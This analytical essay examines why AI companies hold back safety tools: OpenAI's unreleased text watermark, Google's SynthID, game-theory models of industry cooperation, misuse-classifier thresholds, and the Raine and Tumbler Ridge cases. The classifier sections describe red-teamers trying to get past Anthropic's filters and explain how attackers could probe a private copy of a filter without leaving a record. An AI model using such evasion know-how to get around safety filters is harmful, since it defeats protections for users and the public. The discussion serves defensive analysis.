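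OpenAI may have had more work left than the Journal's sources suggested. One of them said releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button", but a detector for schools would also need rules about who could use it and a way to handle disputed results. Putting images and audio first was reasonable for a company with limited staff. These reasons could explain a delay of some months, but they are less convincing for the three years from mid-2023, when the tool was reportedly ready, to mid-2026.

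OpenAI could have shared its text detector with selected groups without making it public. That option weakens one possible defense of delaying both the watermark and the detector, which is that marking text does the public little good if nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI's staff had discussed giving the text detector to educators, and in May 2024 the company invited research labs and journalism non-profits to apply for access to its image detector. Liu and colleagues warn that restricted access requires costly infrastructure and raises questions of fairness and antitrust, but OpenAI accepted at least some of those drawbacks for images. Giving teachers a text detector would have been commercially awkward even with strict limits on access, because the students it caught would have been ChatGPT users.

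### Why Google went ahead

Google announced in May 2024 that its SynthID watermark would cover text, and it marked Gemini's answers while ChatGPT's remained unmarked. Google had already acted alone when Aaronson told Axios in January 2025 that every company was "leery of doing this unilaterally". As of October 2025, Google was still the only company to have deployed a text watermark, according to Liu and colleagues.

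Losing some chatbot users would have hurt Google less than OpenAI, because Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, whereas ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the two companies' finances and not on any record of what Google's managers were thinking.

Access to the detector probably mattered as well, though accounts of who could use Google's conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026 that Google had shipped a public detector more than two years earlier. Aaronson wrote that Google "heavily restricted" who could detect the watermark, which made it of little use to academics who wanted to catch cheats. Aaronson's version fits better with what Google does, which is to make people apply for access to its text detector. Mowshowitz may have been thinking of the code that Google published, but outsiders can't use that code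 to check Gemini's text without Google's key. A student who used Gemini therefore had little reason to fear that a teacher would find the mark. This means Google's experience is some evidence of how much marking text hurts a product, but very little evidence of how much it hurts to let teachers check for the mark.

Google also attracted less attention. It presented the text watermark at its annual developer conference alongside other new products, including a video generator. Mowshowitz notes that people did not get angry at Google as they did at Anthropic in 2026, and he attributes the difference mainly to existing hostility towards Anthropic. Another possibility is that many Gemini users never heard about the watermark. Google's trial on 20 million responses doesn't show which explanation is right, because it tested the quality of marked answers, not how many people would leave if they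 learned that their text was traceable. OpenAI had asked in its survey about a watermark that users knew about.

Google's example weakens the claim that no company could watermark its text unless its competitors did too. OpenAI could also have watermarked every answer and restricted access to the detector. It might have drawn more attention than Google did, since ChatGPT was the chatbot most people associated with cheating.

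### How much the evidence reveals about motive

Aaronson gave the most direct statement about motive in August 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had decided against the watermark, "worried mostly about risks to the product". He explained that customers might dislike the idea and switch to a chatbot without a watermark. His account is more credible because he worked on the tool inside the company. But he also wanted OpenAI to release it, and he does not say whether he was present for the decision or heard the leaders' reasons secondhand.

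His account agrees with what the Journal found in the company's documents. OpenAI had asked its users about this risk, and their answer stayed prominent in later discussions. Fear of losing customers also explains why the company left the text unmarked instead of marking it and restricting the detector, which its public reasons mostly do not explain. Commercial worry was very probably a major reason for the decision, and probably the main one.

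It is less clear whether that worry was decisive. "Mostly" leaves room for other concerns, and the published accounts do not identify who made the final decision or what arguments persuaded them. When staff looked for "less controversial" alternatives in June 2024, they may have been thinking of angry customers, critics worried about second-language writers, or both. The relative importance of these reasons may also have changed between April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old, and 2026. The launch in the EU that October does not show which motive mattered more, because a law that binds every provider both reduces the fear of unmarked rivals and overrides the other objections.

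It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without competitors. The wording of the survey suggests that OpenAI's staff were worried about rivals, but not that the company would otherwise have released the watermark. The Decoder suggests a commercial motive that even a monopolist would have. If readers think less of writing once they know it came from AI, a reliable detector makes a chatbot less useful to paying users. This is The Decoder's own analysis, which it does not attribute to OpenAI's documents.

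## Is this a collective-action problem or a plain conflict of interest?

OpenAI might have released its text watermark if every rival had agreed to do the same, or it might still have refused. The remedy depends on which is true. If AI companies would all gain by watermarking their text together, they need a way to be sure that the others will do it too. If they would lose money even then, an agreement won't help, and someone outside the industry has to change their financial incentives.

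### A model with two firms

Suppose two similar AI companies each decide whether to adopt a safety tool. Count what they earn when neither adopts as zero. Four quantities then matter:

- g is a firm's own gain from adopting, for example through a better reputation, lower liability or cleaner training data.
- a is its loss if it adopts alone.
- b is its loss if both adopt.
- c is its gain if only the rival adopts.

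A firm that adopts alone gets g − a, and if both adopt, each gets g − b. The table shows three cases with a = 10. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of these quantities for a real company.

| Case | g | b | c | Adopt alone | Both adopt | Stay out while the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 10 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
| Assurance game | 6 | 4 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
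| Plain externality | 2 | 4 | Any gain | −8 | −2 | c |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms prefer adopting together, which gives them 2 each, to staying out together, which gives them 0. Yet each does better by staying out whatever the other does. If the rival adopts, staying out pays 10 and adopting pays 2. If the rival stays out, staying out pays 0 and adopting pays −4. Promises don't solve this, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise can earn 10 by breaking its own. An enforced fine of 9 for staying out would solve it by cutting the payoffs for staying out from 10 and 0 to 1 and −9. Both firms would then adopt and get 2 each, so they would have good reason to ask for such a fine.

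In the assurance game, a firm whose rival adopts gets 2 by joining in and only 1 by staying out. If p is the probability that the rival adopts, adopting yields 2p − 4(1 − p) on average and staying out yields p, so a firm should adopt if p is above 0.8. With other numbers, the threshold is (a − g)/(a − b − c). A credible joint announcement can be enough to get both firms to adopt, since neither gains by backing out once it expects the other to go ahead. But a vague statement of good intentions might not make a firm 80% confident that its rival will adopt.

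In the plain externality, joint adoption leaves each firm 2 worse off, so firms that met to coordinate would agree not to adopt. Society could still gain from adoption. If each firm's adoption brought 5 to teachers, readers and other outsiders, the net gain would be 3 per firm. Law or liability can make the firms take those outsiders into account, but a fine large enough to make both adopt would leave each with a payoff of −2, so they have reason to oppose it.

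The difference between a and b comes mostly from customers who would move to an unmarked rival. If all their spending went to that rival, c would equal a − b, or 6 in the first two cases. A company would then get 6 by staying out while its rival adopted, but only 2 from joint adoption, so the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Under that assumption, the same is true whenever a is greater than g. A joint announcement can therefore be enough only if much of what a lone adopter loses does not go to its rival, perhaps because annoyed customers use AI less. OpenAI asked in its survey about customers who might favour a rival, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma if joint adoption would have benefited companies at all.

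A firm will adopt a safety tool without waiting for others if g is larger than a. Google's adoption of its text watermark may be an example, since so few outsiders could check for the watermark.

### What cooperation theory adds

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used a similar two-firm model to analyse AI safety in general. They worried mainly about a race in which a company that spends less on safety can release its system sooner, so its competitors cut their own safety spending to keep up. No company gains a lead, and all of them sell riskier systems than they would have chosen together.

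"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate: they trust each other to cooperate, they benefit greatly if they all cooperate, a firm that cooperates alone loses little, a firm that exploits the others' cooperation gains little, and they all do badly if none of them cooperates.

That last condition can change which case applies. Suppose unmarked text began to hurt AI companies by contaminating their training data or turning the public against them, so that each lost 3 when neither adopted. Joint adoption, at −2, would then be the better outcome, and the plain externality would become a collective-action problem. So a company's refusal in 2023 doesn't reliably show what it would prefer in 2026.

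Repetition also helps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm that breaks an agreement gets 10 once and then nothing if its rival stops cooperating, while a firm that keeps the agreement gets 2 every year. A patient firm will prefer the 2 a year, which overtakes the single 10 after five years. But this only works if the rival notices the breach. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. This is a serious problem for text watermarks, because a rival without the key cannot tell whether the other firm has quietly weakened its mark.

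Industries that police themselves have had the same problem. Askell and colleagues contrast Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemicals industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. They suggest that the institute may work better because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

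An outcome that harms the public is a collective-action problem for producers only if it harms them too, and the authors limit their theory to such cases. They believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but they do not test this.

Askell and colleagues expect markets to encourage safety partly because people pay more for safe products and less for dangerous ones. This works for a car's brakes, but watermarks are a hard case for the theory because a student who buys help with an essay may pay more for text that nobody can trace. A race for speed doesn't explain much about OpenAI's watermark either, since the company had a working prototype before it released ChatGPT. Watermarks best fit Askell and colleagues' discussion of externalities, where they expect companies to invest too little in benefits for people who aren't their customers.

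Competition law can also hinder cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective-action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists to protect that kind of rivalry. An agreement among chatbot makers to stop selling unmarked text would take away something some customers want. The companies' lawyers might hesitate even if the agreement's purpose were good, so firms that want joint adoption have a reason to prefer a public rule to a private deal.

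### Who would leave if every company marked its text?

In OpenAI's survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. This figure helps estimate how much usage OpenAI would lose by marking its text alone. The loss if the rival also marked its text depends on how many of those users would still cut back.

Some would stay because they had no convenient alternative. Others could turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The watermarks described above are part of the software that picks each word, so anyone running the model can leave them out. Monash Lens also predicts that companies beyond the reach of EU law will go on offering unmarked text. Liu and colleagues doubt, for similar reasons, that regulation alone would make watermarks widespread.

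The people most anxious to hide their use of AI may be the most likely to switch to a model that does not mark its output. A school essay does not require the best model, so a student gives up little by using a weaker one. A programmer who needs the strongest model has more reason to put up with a mark. But even a small inconvenience might deter people who cheat to save effort from switching.

A company can also lose business from students who don't switch to a competitor. If a student pays for a chatbot because her teachers can't recognise its writing, a good detector removes her reason to pay, even if every other company offers a detector too. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that AI providers often want to let customers create content with no visible or invisible sign that a machine made it.

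Despite these losses, a company can also gain from watermarking its text. Besides keeping its own model's output out of its training data, it can check whether a competitor has trained a model on its chatbot's answers without permission, since Liu and colleagues note that the watermark can survive in the copy's output. *Adoption of Watermarking* adds that large social media companies may be liable under EU law for spreading harmful content, so those that also build AI models have a reason to watermark what the models produce.

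The company can get all of these gains without releasing a detector that teachers can use or telling customers about the watermark. Liu and colleagues consider this secrecy an advantage because customers won't leave over a watermark they don't know about. But a secret watermark doesn't help anyone outside the company.

The model therefore predicts different choices about marking text and letting teachers check it. If marking text and keeping the detector private brings a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, a firm will do it on its own. If giving teachers the detector adds 1 to the gain and 5 to the loss, even when every rival does the same, no firm will do it voluntarily. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they fit Google's policy of marking Gemini's text while tightly controlling the detector. For OpenAI, the loss from marking alone may have been larger.

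The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go* argued that market incentives would keep companies from watermarking at all. That claim was too broad, since Google watermarked text before any law required it to. The argument is more convincing for detectors that would expose a company's own paying customers.

Liu and colleagues find a more hopeful precedent in Apple's iTunes Store. When Apple began removing copy protection from its songs in 2007, it kept a tag in each file that identified the buyer. Customers accepted the tag because the songs were cheap and easy to buy. But the tag threatened only people who leaked their songs, whereas a classroom detector would affect students using a chatbot for one of its most popular purposes. Apple's tag also protected the sellers' property, so they had a direct reason to want it.

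Part of the text problem requires coordination even among companies that already mark their text. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) finds that no marking method can be interoperable unless providers agree with each other and with regulators. Without such agreement, a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used might have to try five companies' detectors. If each wrongly flags 1% of human essays and their errors are independent, about 5% of honest students will get at least one false flag. A shared system could hold the combined rate to 1%. Once firms have to mark their text, joining such a system resembles an assurance game, because each firm's detector is more useful if the others join too.

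### Adopting a watermark in name only

Unlike the firms in the two-firm model, a real company can announce a watermark that is weak or that no outsider can test. Nemecek and colleagues argue that current incentives favour this symbolic compliance, which improves the company's reputation at little cost. A strong watermark that outsiders can check requires secure systems for managing keys and access, and policy changes may make that investment worthless. They cite a 2023 US executive order promoting watermarking, which the next administration rescinded in 2025.

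Suppose a firm that adopts a symbolic watermark gains 3 points, half of the 6 it gains in the assurance game, and loses only 1, whatever its rival does. It nets 2 points, the same as under full joint adoption, without the risk of being the only firm to adopt fully. A joint announcement might then bring firms favourable publicity but produce only weak watermarks.

Nemecek and colleagues propose common tests of how well marks survive editing, independent auditors who can query a detector without seeing its key, and penalties for companies that fail or refuse an audit. In the model, audits would keep a firm from improving its reputation with a worthless mark, and penalties would make staying out less attractive. Audits would also let firms check whether their rivals were keeping an agreement.

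Their diagnosis is hard to prove because an honest company would also keep its watermark key secret and limit access to its detector for security. Google restricts its text detector but has published its method, its code and the results of a trial on 20 million responses, which is a lot to disclose about a merely symbolic measure. Closed detectors are therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though a refusal to let even an accredited auditor test the watermark would be much stronger.

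If adoption loses money, strict standards won't change that either. Some customers are most likely to leave over a watermark that teachers can rely on, so a high standard may increase b. Common tests and audits could help firms out of a collective-action problem, but in a plain externality most of the incentive to adopt would have to come from penalties.

### Counting AI text instead of catching its users

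Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, suggest lowering the resistance to watermarks by using them differently. A university would check how much of its students' work came from AI, instead of whether AI wrote a particular essay. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. The university could then change how it sets and marks assignments without accusing anyone.

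A detector that is unreliable on single passages can still be used to estimate what share of a large group is marked. For short psychology passages, OpenAI reported detecting 80% of marked text with a false positive target of 1%. At those rates, if a university checks 10,000 such passages and 2,000 are marked, the detector flags about 1,600 of those and 80 others, or 16.8% of the total. The university can then calculate the marked share from the flagged share and the two rates: (0.168 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) = 0.20. With a sample that large, chance alone would rarely shift the estimate by more than one percentage point.

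Susser and colleagues expect this use to provoke less opposition. Employees have less to fear from a count of how much AI text their firm produces than from a test of their own reports, and someone who posts AI content online has little reason to remove a watermark that will never be used against them. In the model, fewer people would leave over the watermark, so a and b would both fall. If b fell from 4 to 1 in the plain externality, each firm would gain 1 from joint adoption and the conflict of interest would disappear. Susser and colleagues also think a few large providers would be enough, because they produce so much of the AI content in circulation.

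But anyone who can use the key to count watermarked essays can also use it to test a single one. A student who is promised that her university wants only totals has to trust the university, the AI company and anyone who later gains access to the detector. The company could refuse to return results for small batches, but the university could submit the same large batch with and without her essay and compare the totals. Unless students believe the promise, they have nearly as much reason to avoid the watermark as before.

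The counts can also be badly wrong if people edit their text. If students had edited all 2,000 marked passages heavily enough to cut the detection rate to 17%, as in OpenAI's test, the detector would flag about 420 passages in total. A university that still assumed a detection rate of 80% would conclude that only 4% of the passages came from AI, when the true share was 20%. It needs to know how much its students edit, which it can't learn from the watermark.

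Susser and colleagues concede that incentives will probably stay misaligned when people use a chatbot to write something, such as student homework, and then submit or publish it elsewhere. An AI company has little reason to produce evidence that its product was involved, even as an aggregate figure. Their proposal is more promising for businesses that want to know how much use they get from the AI they pay for, and for social media companies that run their own image or text generators.

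### Images, classifiers and evaluations

Image marks look more like an assurance game, or a tool that a firm will adopt alone. OpenAI began adding metadata to its images more than two years before EU law required marking. According to Brookings, the voluntary commitments major AI companies made to the White House in 2023 concerned marks for audio and visual media. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* still described OpenAI's watermarking as focused mainly on images and audio. Susser and colleagues report that OpenAI's public checker looks for both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a rival's technology. Companies that saw image marks only as a threat to sales would probably not cooperate this closely.

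The losses are probably smaller for images than for text. A business that uses a generated picture in an advertisement loses little if software can identify its source, while a student may lose a grade if a teacher can identify a generated essay. Image marks also survive common edits better. In a small test by Nemecek and colleagues, all ten compressed or slightly noisy versions of marked images still tested positive, but none of ten paraphrased or summarised versions of marked texts did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because rewriting a text is a bigger change than compressing a picture.

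This evidence has limits too. OpenAI gave up little by starting with easily removed metadata, and the companies took their 2026 steps when the EU's marking duty was about to take effect or already had.

Whether misuse classifiers present a collective-action problem or a conflict of interest depends on the harm. Few customers want instructions for a nerve agent, and a disaster caused by one chatbot would probably damage every AI company, so the companies should all benefit if they all adopt classifiers. But a company that blocks too many harmless questions may lose the customers who ask them to a more permissive rival, which creates a prisoner's dilemma over how strict to be. If many paying customers want the harmful use itself, companies may lose money even if they all adopt classifiers, which is a plain conflict of interest.

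Very large harms can also become externalities, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and faces a 1% chance of causing 5,000 of damage. The expected damage is 50, but the owners' expected loss is only 1. They would turn down a classifier that cost 3 and removed the whole risk. Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophic failures in general.

Evaluations don't fit a model of two identical firms, because publishing comparable results usually makes one firm look worse than the other. The firm that expects to do well will publish even if the other doesn't, while the other faces a plain conflict of interest. Buyers could put pressure on the weaker firm by treating its silence as a bad sign, but only if they know which tests exist and understand the results. Askell and colleagues doubt that most customers can judge the safety of complex AI systems.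 Developing a common test is closer to a collective-action problem, since all firms can share the cost and gain from more reliable methods.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Surveys and public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Watching what happens when competition or the law changes is more informative.

| Observation | Expected in a collective-action problem | Expected in a plain conflict of interest |
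|---|---|---|
| What a firm without close rivals does | It adopts the tool | It still refuses |
| How firms lobby on a rule that binds all of them | For it, with strict enforcement | Against it, or for a version that is easy to satisfy |
| How customers react when every major firm marks its text | Most stay | Many use AI less or turn to unmarked models |
| Who can use the detector once all firms mark | Firms open it to teachers together | Firms mark text but keep teachers out |

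OpenAI came closest to being a dominant firm in the months after it launched ChatGPT, and it did not watermark ChatGPT's text during that time. This is only weak evidence for a conflict of interest, because rivals were already appearing and OpenAI might have struggled to win back customers it lost to them. A better test would be a product people can't easily switch from, such as an AI writing tool built into software their employer requires.

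A company's choices where the law doesn't bind it can also help distinguish an assurance game, in which a firm follows once its rivals have gone ahead, from a prisoner's dilemma. By October 2026, Google and Anthropic were both marking text outside the EU. OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and Rijo reports that it let developers who use its models through its programming interface choose whether to mark text. This suggests either a prisoner's dilemma, in which OpenAI gains by being the unmarked option, or a plain conflict of interest. Other explanations remain possible, because some rivals still weren't marking text outside the EU, and OpenAI described its approach as phased, citing the technology's limitations and unsettled views about its benefits.

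If many developers voluntarily switch the watermark on, then some paying customers value it, and g is larger than individual subscribers' reactions suggest. If hardly any do, competition between AI companies is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Lobbying is harder to interpret. OpenAI publicly supported the EU's Transparency Code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the marking duty, and said it had contributed to the drafting. But the AI Act already contained the duty by then, and even a company that disliked it would want clear instructions and a chance to help write them. It would be stronger evidence of real support if OpenAI asked for the same duty in countries that don't have one, or pressed for stricter audits than its rivals wanted. Private submissions to governments would be better evidence than blog posts, since a company can praise a rule in public and try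 to weaken it in a meeting.

The EU's marking rules now make it possible to test b. Axios reported that providers had until 2 December 2026 to bring their older models into line with the rules, so from that date customers there should find it much harder to get unmarked text from a major company. Researchers could compare how use of open-weight models changes in the EU and elsewhere, especially among students. If the marked chatbots keep their European customers even where teachers can use the detectors, then companies were mostly afraid of losing business to rivals that didn't mark their text.

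## Do companies hold back misuse classifiers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run misuse classifiers on their chatbots and describe them in public, so neither has shelved these tools as OpenAI shelved its text watermark. A company can still withhold a classifier by keeping it to itself, leaving it switched off in a product that needs it, or running it without acting on what it flags. Ignored flags are the hardest for outsiders to notice, because the company can truthfully say that its safeguards are running.

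### How a threshold turns a score into a refusal

A misuse classifier scores each prompt or reply for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the company sets, the product might refuse to answer, show a warning or a helpline number, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process for violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company bans the user if they find a serious enough violation. It notifies the police only when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

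Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them from people who want help with a crime, and the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100. The numbers in the table are invented, but real classifiers show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests refused | Extra innocent refusals per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 20 | |
| 70 | 80 | 300 | About 9 |
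| 50 | 95 | 2,000 | About 113 |

The classifier distinguishes harmful requests from innocent ones equally well in all three rows; only the threshold changes. Lowering it from 90 to 70 catches 30 more harmful requests and refuses 280 more innocent ones. Lowering it again to 50 catches only another 15 harmful requests and refuses another 1,700 innocent ones.

The harm from a low threshold falls mostly on the product, since a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist plotting a murder may try another chatbot after a refusal. Suppose a missed harmful request does 200 times as much damage, on average, as a wrongful refusal. Of the three thresholds, 50 is then best for society, since 200 is more than 113. But if only a tenth of that damage comes back to the company, through lawsuits or bad publicity, its ratio is 20 and it does best with a threshold of 70, even though the same classifier would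 serve society better at 50.

The right threshold also depends on the action a flag triggers. At a threshold of 50, fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, which may be good enough for showing a helpline number but not for calling the police. Human reviewers can catch the mistakes, but if each flag takes five minutes to read, they would need about 175 hours a day at that threshold, compared with 32 hours at a threshold of 70. Human review also means strangers read many innocent people's conversations.

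### What the newest classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on how much misuse classifiers increase refusals and computing. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from a written set of rules about what a chatbot may and may not help with, and are mainly meant to block help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in the sample, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

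The newer version adds only about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It saves compute by working in two stages. A program called a probe, which needs very little compute, screens every exchange using the activity inside Claude's own network, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier. If that classifier added 24% to the compute for each exchange it checked, but checked only one in 50, it would add about half a percent overall.

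*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 at the earlier version's rate of 0.38%. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the older one is an increase measured on a sample and the newer one comes from the first week of live use. Some of the 500 would be real attempts at misuse, so fewer than 500 legitimate requests would be refused.

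At these rates, neither the expense nor the annoyance to customers is a good reason for a large AI company to go without a classifier for weapons of mass destruction. The figures are much weaker evidence about classifiers for violence or self-harm, because many customers write about despair, crime or war for legitimate reasons, often in the same words as the people those classifiers are meant to catch.

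### Which classifiers can outsiders use?

Meta has released the weights of its Llama Guard classifiers (the files needed to run them) since December 2023, so any developer can use them to check what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, under a licence that permits commercial use, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to a text and gives its reasoning, so a gaming forum and a medical site can use the same model with different rules.

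OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for harms that change quickly and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a specialised classifier. But TechInformed reports that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow or expensive to run on every message.

OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an initiative that offers safety software to anyone. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls OpenAI the second major technology company to release important safety software through the initiative, and points out that nobody can withdraw the model later. This is an advantage over a classifier that a company offers only through its own servers, since the company can change or discontinue it at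 any time.

| Classifier | Can outsiders run it? | What outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard | Yes, on their own computers | Method and weights |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes, on their own computers | Weights and a technical report |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Only through OpenAI's servers | The scores it returns |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | No | Method and test results |

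These releases let small companies use OpenAI's technology, but they do not show outsiders how OpenAI sets ChatGPT's safeguards. TechInformed reports that gpt-oss-safeguard builds on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, but OpenAI keeps the thresholds and detailed instructions that turn a score into a ban or a refusal private.

Fear of losing users doesn't explain why a company wouldn't publish a classifier. When OpenAI gave other developers a filter, ChatGPT subscribers had no obvious reason to leave. Publishing a classifier can even help sales or adoption. Meta, for example, gives away its language models, and a free filter makes them safer to build on.

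Anthropic has a different commercial reason to keep its classifiers private. It trained the early version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it sold, so publishing that classifier would have given away much of a product. The probe in the newer version would be of little use to anyone else because it works on Claude's internal activity. Anthropic has shared the method and the results, which other companies can use to build their own classifiers.

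### Does secrecy make a filter safer?

The security case for keeping a classifier secret is that anyone with a copy can test requests on it in private, as often as they like, without leaving a record or risking a ban. On a company's own servers, repeated refusals are a warning sign. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks on their system by looking for users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which is 100 times the rate for ordinary traffic. A company would not see these refusals if attackers practised on their own copy.

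Cunningham and colleagues also had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight of the test's forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that the system works on Anthropic's servers, although some attempts may have partly succeeded. But the test didn't measure how well the system would hold up if attackers had their own copy, so it can't show how much safety the secrecy adds.

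Secrecy also has drawbacks. A small company that can't afford to build a good classifier has to do without one or buy access from a competitor. Researchers can't check whether a private filter wrongly refuses one group of people more than another, and a company can cite security as a reason to keep a poor filter confidential. A company can publish a classifier without exposing everything built around it, since each developer can choose its own rules and thresholds and watch for suspicious accounts.

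Companies faced a similar choice over images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a short numerical fingerprint called a hash. Microsoft donated it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse that shares hashes of known abuse images with technology companies. The companies compare the hash of each upload with the shared hashes, so they can recognise known images without keeping copies. In 2019 Facebook went further and published the code of its own image-matching program, PDQ.

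This precedent shows that rivals can share safety tools on a large scale without making everything public. Facebook could publish a matching method while the clearinghouse kept control of its lists. AI companies could likewise publish a basic classifier and share their examples of recent misuse only with each other and vetted researchers. Nemecek and colleagues proposed a similar division for watermark detectors.

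But hash-sharing was an easier case. The images are illegal, so a company has no legitimate customers to lose by blocking them. Hash matching also only checks whether an upload is a close copy of a known image, whereas a misuse classifier has to infer the meaning of a new sentence and its author's intent. Two companies can use the same list of hashes with few disputes, but a medical chatbot and a homework helper may need very different thresholds for a question about drugs. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument for sharing classifiers with vetted organisations than for publishing them in full.

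### Flags without action: the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, is the most detailed public description of a classifier whose flags allegedly led to no effective action. No court has yet decided whether the complaint's account is accurate.

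The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

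If these numbers are right, a high threshold can't explain the lack of intervention, because even a 90% threshold would have triggered an action 23 times. The complaint also says the system gave the last image Adam uploaded, which showed the preparations for his death, a 0% score for self-harm risk. OpenAI may therefore have had enough warning over several months but none from the most important image. Its logs could show whether its live system produced the alleged scores at the time.

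The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of choosing not to use existing safeguards to stop conversations about suicide. They say that it could analyse whole conversations for signs of a growing crisis, and that it already refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. The copyright refusals show that ChatGPT could refuse a category of request, but not that OpenAI had a reliable tool for recognising a crisis across months of messages. Refusing to provide song lyrics also carries little risk, while abruptly ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person more isolated.

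OpenAI said in a November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT did, since it can suggest a helpline many times without ending a conversation or alerting a person, so the dispute is partly about which action a flag should trigger.

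On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post also acknowledged cases in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing" (quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). Such underestimation could explain the image that scored 0%, but not the 23 messages that scored above 90%.

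OpenAI has since changed what happens after some flags. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, and its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says parents may receive a notification if the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In April 2026 the company said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs across long conversations, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These changes show that OpenAI could connect its classifiers to a human response, but not that it had a finished version before Adam died and held it back.

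The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which a single court in San Francisco now handles together. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. There is no public sign yet of a trial date or a ruling on the merits in the Raine case.

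### When a flag leads to a ban but not to the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government that a human reviewer had examined the account and that the company had banned it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The killer then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

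In this case, the classifier flagged the account and OpenAI banned it. The disagreement is about the threshold for alerting the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says that some employees had urged the company to do so. Edelson PC (2026), which also represents plaintiffs in this case, says the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account today. The company also promised to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

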